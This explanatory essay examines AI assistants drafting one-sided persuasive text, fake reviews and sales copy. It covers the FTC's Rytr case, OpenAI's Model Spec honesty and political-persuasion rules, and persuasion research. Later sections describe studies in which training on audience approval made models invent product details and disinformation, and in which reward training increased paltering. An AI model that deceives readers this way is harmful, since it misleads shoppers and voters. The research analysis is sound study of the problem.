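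Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers" or any other tool that someone might use for a false advertisement. After Ferguson became chairman, the agency reopened the case and canceled the ban on December 22, 2025. It acted under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation.

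The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception:

- It supplies the deceptive marketing material itself.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive consumers illegally.

The FTC decided that its own complaint hadn't established any of these. In the complaint, the agency had conceded that generating an editable first draft of a review was a legitimate use. It hadn't alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of one. The agency also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint offered no evidence of harm and gave too little weight to the tool's benefits.

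Ferguson's comparison to a pencil is partly right. A company that sells a general writing tool usually doesn't know how the text is used, and it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for every lie that somebody writes with it. But a pencil doesn't add claims that its user never made. If a man asks for a blender review, gives only the blender's name and gets back a story about his morning smoothies and how the blender crushed ice in ten seconds, the tool has invented the experience, even if he is the one who posts it.

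An AI assistant also receives information that a pencil maker never gets. If a company asks for thirty five-star reviews from thirty different customers, the request shows that the customers aren't real. That seems to count as reason to know, at least morally, whether or not a court would attribute the contents of one conversation to the developer. The assistant can't infer this when a user asks for help with one review. It can ask him what happened with the blender, or leave blanks for him to fill in, which keeps the legitimate use the FTC identified and removes most of the problem.

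The canceled order doesn't settle what a developer owes to readers. The FTC found that the complaint lacked the facts to show a violation, but it promised to pursue people who use AI to break the law.

### Britain's ban and OpenAI's own

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It defines them as reviews that claim to be based on a person's genuine experience but aren't. Businesses may not submit or commission them. The Act also prohibits offering businesses services that facilitate fake reviews, so a company marketing a tool to sellers for that purpose would face more legal risk in Britain than in the United States. Websites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones, whereas the American rule doesn't require sites to investigate. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the ban,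 can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) also prohibits people from using ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on websites as well as write, to deceive others for financial gain. It lists "generating false reviews or testimonials" as an example. This rule applies to users, while the Model Spec covers how the model itself should behave. The rule clearly covers Dana, but it is less clear whether it covers the man with the blender, who told the truth about everything he mentioned and made no money from it.

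### What a fair one-sided draft looks like

A fair draft can still argue for one side throughout. Its factual claims are true, it reports only experiences that somebody had, and it doesn't give the impression that the other side has no case.

The resident's op-ed could meet this standard without a paragraph on rents. It would praise low-rise streets, give the source of its sunlight figure and describe only what she has seen from her own window. It wouldn't claim that the cap has no drawbacks or that only developers oppose it. The assistant can leave out the objections, as she asked, without denying that they exist.

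The other texts need more, because their readers rely on them for particular facts. The sales page can promise wonderful sleep as long as it warns about the drug interaction. The review can give five stars, but it has to mention that the motor cuts out. It could say, "The motor cuts out if I don't let it rest between batches, but I'd buy it again tomorrow."

Users may worry that fairness will make their writing less persuasive. Research on *two-sided messages*, which present opposing arguments as well as the writer's own, suggests that the effect depends on whether the writer answers the opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reports that messages that refuted objections were somewhat more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that mentioned objections without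 refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.

These effects are small. If half of all readers came to agree with the writer, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who read the refutation agreed, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided version. If the text mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them, about 47.5% of its readers would agree, compared with 52.5% of those who read the one-sided version.

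The effects also vary a great deal. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined all 107 comparisons, with and without refutation, and found an average correlation of −0.002, or practically no difference. But they estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. So a writer can't assume that either refuting opposing arguments or leaving them out will win readers over. The evidence is thinnest for sales copy, since few studies have tested refutation in advertisements.

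Other features of a fair draft also seem to make it slightly more persuasive. In O'Keefe's earlier review, messages were more persuasive when they named their sources (a correlation of 0.07 across 13 studies) and when they spelled out their supporting arguments (0.14 across 18 studies). Most of the studies on sources used fairly reputable ones, so naming a poor source may not have the same benefit.

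The assistant therefore has a practical reason to tell the resident that her op-ed might do better if it raised the problem of rents and answered it. She could argue that the city can make room for more homes by allowing three-story buildings on streets where it now permits only houses. She decides whether to include an answer, and it has to be one she believes.

The man with the blender can't give that answer, because the motor really cuts out when it gets hot. Mentioning this will probably make his review a little less persuasive, and shoppers should be a little less keen on a blender that does this.

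## What AI developers' rules say about readers

Whether an assistant would tell shoppers about the blender's motor depends partly on which company built the assistant. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave and separate rules for how people may use the output. Both mention readers, but leave it mostly to the user to protect them.

### An honesty rule that users can switch off

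OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec says that by default the assistant should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". Developers are businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. The tenant who reads the resident's op-ed is a third party, so the rule is partly for people like him.

An assistant breaks OpenAI's rule if it intentionally makes untrue statements or deliberately withholds information that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". The resident is the user, and she already knows that her op-ed leaves out rents. On a literal reading, a false statement to the tenant would therefore break the rule, but an omission would not. OpenAI may not have intended this, since the quoted sentence begins by mentioning third parties.

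The honesty rule is also fairly weak. OpenAI gives every section of the Model Spec a level of authority, and honesty is a *user-level default*, which applies until a user or developer explicitly says otherwise. Neither users nor developers can switch off a *root-level rule*. Context alone can override a *guideline*, so someone who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't need to add that swearing is fine.

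The shop owner told the assistant to leave out that half her customers arrive by bus. That explicit instruction overrides the default, so the assistant may write the letter her way. The woman selling the sleep remedy asked only for a page that would get visitors to buy. Only an explicit instruction can override the honesty rule, so her request doesn't permit the assistant to hide the drug interaction. If she then tells the assistant to drop the warning, the honesty rule no longer prevents it from doing so, though OpenAI's rules on physical harm might.

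So the default protects readers from deception only when the user hasn't asked for it. If the tenant has a right not to be misled, OpenAI lets the resident waive it for him, which she has no authority to do. OpenAI could reply that the rule was never a promise to third parties. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. On this reading, the company assumes that most users don't want to mislead anyone, and drops the assumption when a user says otherwise. The rule is then coherent, but it doesn't protect third parties from the users most likely to harm them.

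OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 update that added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how to handle false premises. The notes mention no change to the honesty rule or the rules on politics.

### People who can't see the instructions

Some of OpenAI's examples involve users who don't know what the assistant has been told. In one, a business tells the assistant to call itself Fred and to deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI approves the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." In another, a business tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI generally allows this, though it acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. In both cases, it adds that misleading people this way may violate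 its usage policies, which set out what people may do with its products.

OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where the assistant must not let a third party's customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The tenant is in a similar position to a ChatGPT user whose answers a third party has slanted, because he is reading text shaped by an instruction he didn't give and can't see, but the rule doesn't cover him. Leaving readers unprotected is defensible for an op-ed, whose readers don't expect a neutral answer, but not for the blender review.

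### Whose expectation of truth counts

In an example from OpenAI's rules, a user writing a satirical news article asks the assistant to make up official government statistics. OpenAI approves a reply in which the Ministry of Finance reports 2.3% unemployment and a 50% drop in inflation. The company explains, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

The reply can't deceive the user, who asked for invented numbers, and it won't deceive many readers as long as the article looks like satire. The user and the readers expect the same thing, so it makes no difference whose expectations we consider.

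But suppose the user leaves out the word "satirical" and asks for made-up official statistics for an article about the economy. He still doesn't expect the truth, so by OpenAI's explanation the assistant still isn't lying, but his readers will think the numbers are real. Similarly, a blender company that orders a testimonial from Dana in Ohio knows she doesn't exist, while the shoppers who read it don't know she was made up.

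We could ask whether the reader, rather than the user, has a reasonable expectation of truth. The satirical statistics would still be acceptable, but Dana's testimonial would not. The op-ed could still leave out rents, because the tenant doesn't expect an opinion page to give both sides. But it couldn't include an invented figure for lost sunlight, because he expects the figures to be real.

An assistant can't ask readers what they expect, but it can often infer this from the request, because most requests name a kind of text and people have roughly similar expectations of a review or a news report. If the request leaves readers' expectations unclear, the assistant can label any invented figures in the draft as invented. A user who wants to deceive readers would then have to remove the labels himself.

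### Arguing any side on request

A separate OpenAI rule covers requests like the resident's op-ed. By default, the assistant should "generally fulfill requests to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", and OpenAI gives the three-story cap as an example. OpenAI also approves a critique of its own decision not to make all its models openly available, and a defense of taxes for a user who says taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind.

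One example is less one-sided than the rest. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply first mentions that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions, then lists achievements such as industrialization. OpenAI doesn't explain when an argument needs such a qualification. The height cap argument evidently doesn't, perhaps because much less is at stake. A qualification inside the argument is more useful to readers than a separate note to the user, since it stays in the text unless the user takes it out.

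OpenAI defends this openness as intellectual freedom. It doesn't want the assistant to avoid topics in ways that "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". This argument is partly about readers, who would hear less about height caps if assistants refused to argue for them. It is a good reason to write the resident's op-ed, but not to mislead readers in it, because a fair one-sided draft puts her viewpoint before the public just as well.

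OpenAI recognizes that omissions can influence people. It forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. The op-ed may steer the tenant in the same way. OpenAI allows the op-ed because the agenda is the resident's, not the assistant's. That difference matters a good deal for the assistant's trustworthiness, but it doesn't help the tenant.

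### Persuasion aimed at particular people

OpenAI forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This is a root-level rule, so users can't switch it off. OpenAI allows political persuasion for a broad or unspecified audience, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

The assistant may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, but not a letter to 32-year-old Black men in support of abortion bans, or posts that use the economic anxieties of young British adults to turn them against their government. If a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbor John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor, the assistant should refuse and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him.

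The resident's op-ed is for anyone who reads the paper, so this rule allows it. The shop owner's letter is harder to classify because it is meant to change one official's mind about a public decision. OpenAI doesn't define "manipulate". The request about John involves exploiting a weakness, but the one about abortion bans specifies only the letter's readers and what it should convince them of. An ordinary letter to an official is presumably allowed. The shop owner's request would be closer to the one about John if it mentioned that the official nearly lost his job over parking last year and asked the assistant to exploit that.

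This rule concerns how closely a text is tailored to its audience, not whether it is candid. It would allow an op-ed for the whole city that omitted a decisive objection, and it could forbid an accurate letter written to appeal to one demographic group. Other rules may prohibit the op-ed, but users can switch off the honesty default.

OpenAI applies the rule even to users who want to be persuaded. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is especially interested in AI policy is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and asks the assistant to change his view. OpenAI rejects both a flat refusal and a reply that argues directly that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. In the approved reply, the assistant explains that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion, then offers neutral information on the issues he cares about and some general arguments for the other candidate.

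If the man is telling the truth, he has agreed to the persuasion and nobody is deceiving him. But the assistant can't check that he is telling the truth, and a campaign worker could type the same message, copy the reply and send it to fathers in their forties. OpenAI's reason for the rule is that otherwise anyone could get around it by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

Here OpenAI limits what a consenting user can have in order to protect a reader who may not exist. It is equally unsure about the readers of one-sided writing, but there it lets the user decide. One defense of this difference is that the father loses little, since he still gets information and general arguments, whereas a ban on one-sided writing would take away something that many people, including the resident, have good reasons to want. OpenAI's own reason for the stricter rule is caution while its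 models become more persuasive.

### What users may not do with the text

The usage policies make the user responsible. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as of November 2025, forbid using its services for deceit, fraud, scams, spam or impersonation, and for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent had also forbidden false reviews.

A 2026 help article, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions apply to everyone, not just official campaigns. These are some of its examples:

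| Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver | Creating campaign emails, texts, direct messages or robocalls |
| Brainstorming slogans that someone will deliver | Writing messages for individual voters or segments, even if a human reviews them |
| Summarizing polls and research for internal use | Deciding which voter should get which message |
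| Preparing staff memos and planning events | Creating fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters or comments |

OpenAI wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Most of the permitted writing stays inside the campaign or is delivered to the public by a person. The prohibited uses involve scale, targeting or pretense. None is prohibited for being one-sided, so a speech that leaves out everything good about the other candidate is acceptable.

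The resident isn't campaigning in this sense, because the council will decide on the cap, not voters. Even if the cap were on a ballot, a single op-ed would hardly be scaled messaging. The shop owner is writing to an official to influence a decision, which is lobbying in the ordinary sense. The usage policies prohibit lobbying, but the help article defines only campaigning. OpenAI probably doesn't mean to stop a shopkeeper from writing to her own city, but a cautious user couldn't be sure of that from the wording.

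The rules for the model differ from the rules for its users. The assistant may write a post praising Candidate X because the post is for a broad audience, but a user who has it produce such posts for a campaign violates the usage policies. The user is responsible for knowing this, since the assistant can write each post without breaking its own rules.

In April 2025 OpenAI began to rely more on these policies. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and decided to handle the risk through its terms of service and other measures outside the framework. Previously OpenAI assessed how persuasive a model was regardless of who might use it, whereas it can enforce a ban on campaigning only after a user breaks it and OpenAI finds out.

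### Other companies' policies

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In an archived version, the company forbade people to use its products to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", or to contact officials to influence specific policies. Read literally, this would have ruled out both the op-ed and the letter about the bus lane.

Anthropic has since dropped the general ban on advocacy. It now prohibits using personal profiles to target voters, creating fake political movements, producing political content designed to mislead voters, and sending voters or officials automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin. In a 2026 test of its election safeguards, Anthropic treated requests to create campaign content as legitimate. So OpenAI restricts campaign messages mainly because of their scale, whereas Anthropic is more concerned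 with whether they deceive people, target them individually or hide their origin.

Google's policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids passing off generated content as solely a human's work in order to deceive. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits fake reviews and presenting the models' output as human-written. xAI's more general 2025 policy lets people use the company's service as they see fit if they obey the law, don't harm others and respect its safeguards.

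Several of these rules would help readers learn that a text came from an AI. But in the labeling experiments, people who knew this were persuaded about as much as people who didn't. None of the rules would require the resident to tell the tenant that she had asked the AI for only one side.

### How closely models follow the rules

A rule in the Model Spec helps readers only if models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against the companies' published rules. It focused on whether each company's model followed that company's rules, as judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on an earlier version of Claude's Constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on the Model Spec but scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

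That is a poor result for a rule that users aren't supposed to be able to switch off. But both models are old now, and OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. A model may also misapply a rule in the same way when it judges answers as when it writes them, so agreement between its judgments and its answers doesn't guarantee that either is right. The audit also doesn't show that Anthropic's model followed its rules better, since each company's model had different rules.

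*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. The older GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Each point gets fewer than three conversations on average, so the test can't show much about any single rule. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the totals don't reflect how important each rule is, and that the conversations are everyday ones, not attempts to trick the model. A campaign worker posing as a 41-year-old father is trying to trick the model, so these pass rates may be too high for the cases where the rule on manipulation matters most. Some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after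 training them.

Scores were higher on Anthropic's election test, which used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. It is easier to score well when requests are clearly harmful or clearly legitimate, and the shop owner's letter wouldn't fit neatly into either group.

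A high compliance score also doesn't mean that a model treats readers well. The Model Spec permits an op-ed that leaves out rents, so a model passes by writing it and fails if it refuses for the tenant's sake. Better compliance would protect readers from what OpenAI forbids, such as a letter that exploits John's insecurities, but not from a user who has switched off the honesty default.

### Should the assistant or the company protect readers?

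OpenAI has a good argument for leaving much of this to its usage policies. It considers scams and spam hard to prevent through the model's behavior because they depend on what people do with a text after it is written, which the assistant rarely sees. If the assistant refused whenever somebody might misuse a text, it would turn away many people with good reasons for asking.

An assistant can't always settle doubts about a request by asking the user. OpenAI tells its assistant never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The assistant could still ask who will read a letter so that it can write a better one, but users can lie about that too.

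OpenAI can see patterns that aren't visible in a single conversation. One request for a letter about a bus lane reveals little, but four hundred requests from the same account, each for a letter in a different shop owner's name, are suspicious. The company can watch for unusual activity, block requests, respond to reports and restrict accounts.

But a developer can enforce its rules only if somebody notices a violation. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate personalized campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited them, and concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing the policy. Readers can't help much, because the tenant reading the op-ed doesn't know that an AI drafted it, let alone which company's AI. Restricting an account after a text has appeared also doesn't correct what readers now believe because of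 the text.

A ban on deceit also relies on users to recognize that they are deceiving someone. In the bargaining experiments, people who misled others with true statements considered themselves much more honest than the people they misled considered them. The shop owner could read OpenAI's policy and sincerely conclude that it doesn't apply to her, because every sentence in her letter is true.

Sometimes the assistant has information that the company's monitoring would probably miss. The shop owner told it who would read her letter and which fact to leave out, so uncertainty about where the text will go doesn't excuse the assistant.

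OpenAI's rule on tailored political persuasion shows that a developer can protect readers without knowing who they are. A similar rule could protect readers from invented testimony with little inconvenience to honest users. The assistant would decline to make up a customer's experience for a real product page, whatever the user said, and offer to write up a real customer's experience instead. The rule would need an exception for fiction and satire, where readers don't take the testimony as evidence.

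A similar rule against leaving out objections would have much greater drawbacks. It would prevent the resident from getting her op-ed, even though the tenant knows that opinion pieces argue for one side.

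## How far persuasive AI text moves readers, and what happens to its accuracy

The more one-sided text sways readers, the more they benefit from a rule that protects them. Experiments suggest that a single article changes readers' views a little, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and that people who talk with a persuasive AI change theirs more. Several methods that make AI more persuasive also make its claims less accurate.

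### Texts that can't answer back

The tenant reads the op-ed once and can't ask it questions, so the experiments closest to his situation use fixed messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated it again. Some read an argument for the policy written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models at the time. In two of the experiments, others read an argument written by an ordinary person. A control group read a neutral text, such as a history of skiing.

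The AI's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8, compared with the control group. The human messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, respectively, so neither kind of writer did reliably better. In the third experiment, the AI's messages on policies such as a carbon tax raised support by about 3 points. When asked who had written the message on assault weapons, 94% of those who had read the AI's version thought it was a human.

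Newer models have produced larger shifts. In the labeling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, GPT-4o's messages raised support by nearly ten points, though on policies that few people had firm opinions about. The tenant may never have thought about building heights, so he could be more like those participants than like someone with a settled view on guns.

It is less clear that AI writes more persuasively than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, and results varied widely from study to study. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested short appeals for charities. About 1,300 people in two experiments each read six posts and could donate part of a real ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than those by people trained in behavioral science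 or by ordinary writers whom the researchers paid to raise as much as they could.

So the op-ed would probably influence the tenant about as much if the resident had written it herself, and the assistant mostly saves her an afternoon's work.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

The woman selling the sleep remedy could also put a chatbot on her page and tell it to persuade visitors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasive conversations, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a position, and measured people's agreement with it before and after a chat averaging nine minutes.

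Some participants in the UK study read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation with the AI. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Messages moved participants by about 7 points and conversations by about 10. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the UK study was much larger.

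Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply from at least 12 candidates (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
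| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to pick the candidate reply it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. This helped much less with commercial models, adding about 0.6 points.

Personal information made surprisingly little difference, given how much OpenAI's rules emphasize the risk of persuasion aimed at particular people. Model size matters even less for fixed messages. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) attributes larger models' advantage in these messages mostly to staying coherent and on topic, which smaller models can do nearly as well.

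Anyone can tell an assistant to use facts and evidence, so the effect of that instruction is the result most relevant to ordinary users, but it varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17 percentage points to 13. With or without the instruction, the models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. They raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

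The instruction seems to work by increasing the number of claims. In the UK study, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In a harder test of AI persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI systems against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were still 4.6 points more persuasive.

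The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still lost to the AI. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about 55 words, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

An opinion page imposes a similar limit. Every writer gets the same seven hundred words, and a human can spend all week on them. This may be why AI and human writers are similarly persuasive when the text is fixed.

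### Attention, time and action

Nearly all of these experiments paid people for their attention. Outside a survey, the tenant might read two lines of the op-ed and stop. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters for chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, the assistant argued against some voters' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey.

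The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single survey conversation shifted it by 0.36. This amounts to a change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month of about 1 percentage point after the eight weeks and 21 points after the conversation. Four in ten of the people whose assistant had the hidden instruction never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. Those who did encounter it also moved much less than people in the survey conversation. A typical mention was 54 words long, in a chat about something else.

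That is strong evidence against applying the survey results to ordinary chatbot use, but it applies unevenly to fixed texts. Many subscribers will skip the resident's op-ed, so its average effect on the town must be smaller than any experiment suggests. The survey conditions are less artificial for readers who have a reason to read the text. Shoppers look for reviews, people who can't sleep will read a page about a remedy closely, and the transport official opens letters as part of the job.

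Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 UK study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect became too small to detect. This decline is reassuring if the council votes on the height cap next year, but it doesn't help a shopper who buys the blender two minutes after reading the review.

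Opinions also don't reliably predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Supplying facts, among the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still increased signing. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause.

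The sales page for the sleep remedy may work in a similar way. It can succeed by getting visitors who half believe in herbal medicine to click the button, without converting anyone who doubts it. A study of opinions wouldn't detect most of that effect.

### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 UK study, an AI model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

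The share of accurate claims was lower where persuasion was strongest. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when they told it to use other strategies. The facts-and-evidence instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor but 12.5 points less accurate. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies lowered the open models' accuracy by only 2.2 points.

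Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining everything that raised persuasion would make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average system made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

Asking for facts may produce more falsehoods because any position has only so many good facts in its favor. A model that has to supply 25 will use up the well-supported ones and continue with whatever sounds right. If so, persuasion comes from the number of claims, and the false ones are a byproduct.

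Most of the evidence suggests that false claims don't themselves make AI more persuasive. Telling one large model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In the contest with human experts, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

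If so, a false claim helps the resident only if she has run out of true ones, which should rarely happen in an op-ed with room for perhaps ten claims. Her op-ed therefore loses very little persuasiveness if an assistant refuses to invent a figure for lost sunlight. But readers don't seem to notice false claims, so they won't think less of her op-ed if it includes one.

More persuasive methods don't always reduce accuracy. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them nearly 5 points more accurate and no less persuasive. Among the newer models in the contest with human experts, some were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate. But an assistant may not be equally reliable on both sides of a question. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that in elections in all three countries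 studied, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

People probably changed their minds partly because they learned something. Most of the claims were accurate, and someone who hears a sound argument for the first time ought to be moved by it. This is a serious point in favor of persuasive AI.

But the models could push people either way. In the experiment on basic income, a single conversation moved supporters against the policy and opponents toward it. Both groups may have ended up better informed, since each heard the case it was less likely to know. The tenant, by contrast, had no view on the height cap, and the op-ed gives him one side of it. He resembles the shopper who saw four favorable tests out of ten and became too confident in the blender, even though every result was real.

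### Training on the audience's approval

The resident asks for a persuasive text and takes what she gets. A company with thousands of products to sell could go further and train a model on what its customers respond to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. ("Moloch" is a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

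The researchers started with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, the model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote competing texts about it. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each picked the text they preferred and explained why. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the majority's favorite. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the simulated audience's comments.

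GPT-4o then checked the texts for deception, and human raters checked its judgments. These are the results of the version with comments:

| Task and model | How often the audience preferred the trained model to the original | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
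| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation from Qwen on social media, which was a rise from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. In sales, Llama went from 23 misleading pitches in a thousand to 26. Their abstract also presents a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures came from different versions of the training.

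The deceptions were often tiny. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

A simulated audience may like things that real people don't. To check, the researchers showed people pairs of sales texts, one by the original Llama and one by the trained Llama, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text 56.2% of the time, almost as often as the simulated customers did. That answers this concern for one model and one task, but nobody has shown that voters or social media users would react as their simulated versions did.

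The process resembles the training that makes assistants sycophantic, except that it rewards the reader's approval instead of the user's. In both cases, people approve of a text before they know whether it is true. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so the model was not penalized for inventing details. If they had bought the watch case and handled it before choosing, the training would have rewarded different pitches.

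Nobody has to want deception for this to happen. Suppose one draft in ten contains an invented detail, and a draft with one beats an honest draft 60% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) A company compares drafts in pairs and keeps the winners. The share of winners with an invented detail is:

0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.118, or 11.8%.

That is barely more than before. But if the model learns to write drafts like the winning ones and the company repeats the process, the share reaches 22% after five rounds and 43% after ten.

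This is compatible with the finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones. The pitch that mentioned silicone was compared with pitches that didn't name a material. An invented detail can be more persuasive than no detail, though not more persuasive than an equally good true one.

### Misleading without saying anything false

A check for false claims would miss the blender page that answers a question about overheating with a true statement about a one-minute test. Training can also increase such paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers studied small models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users.

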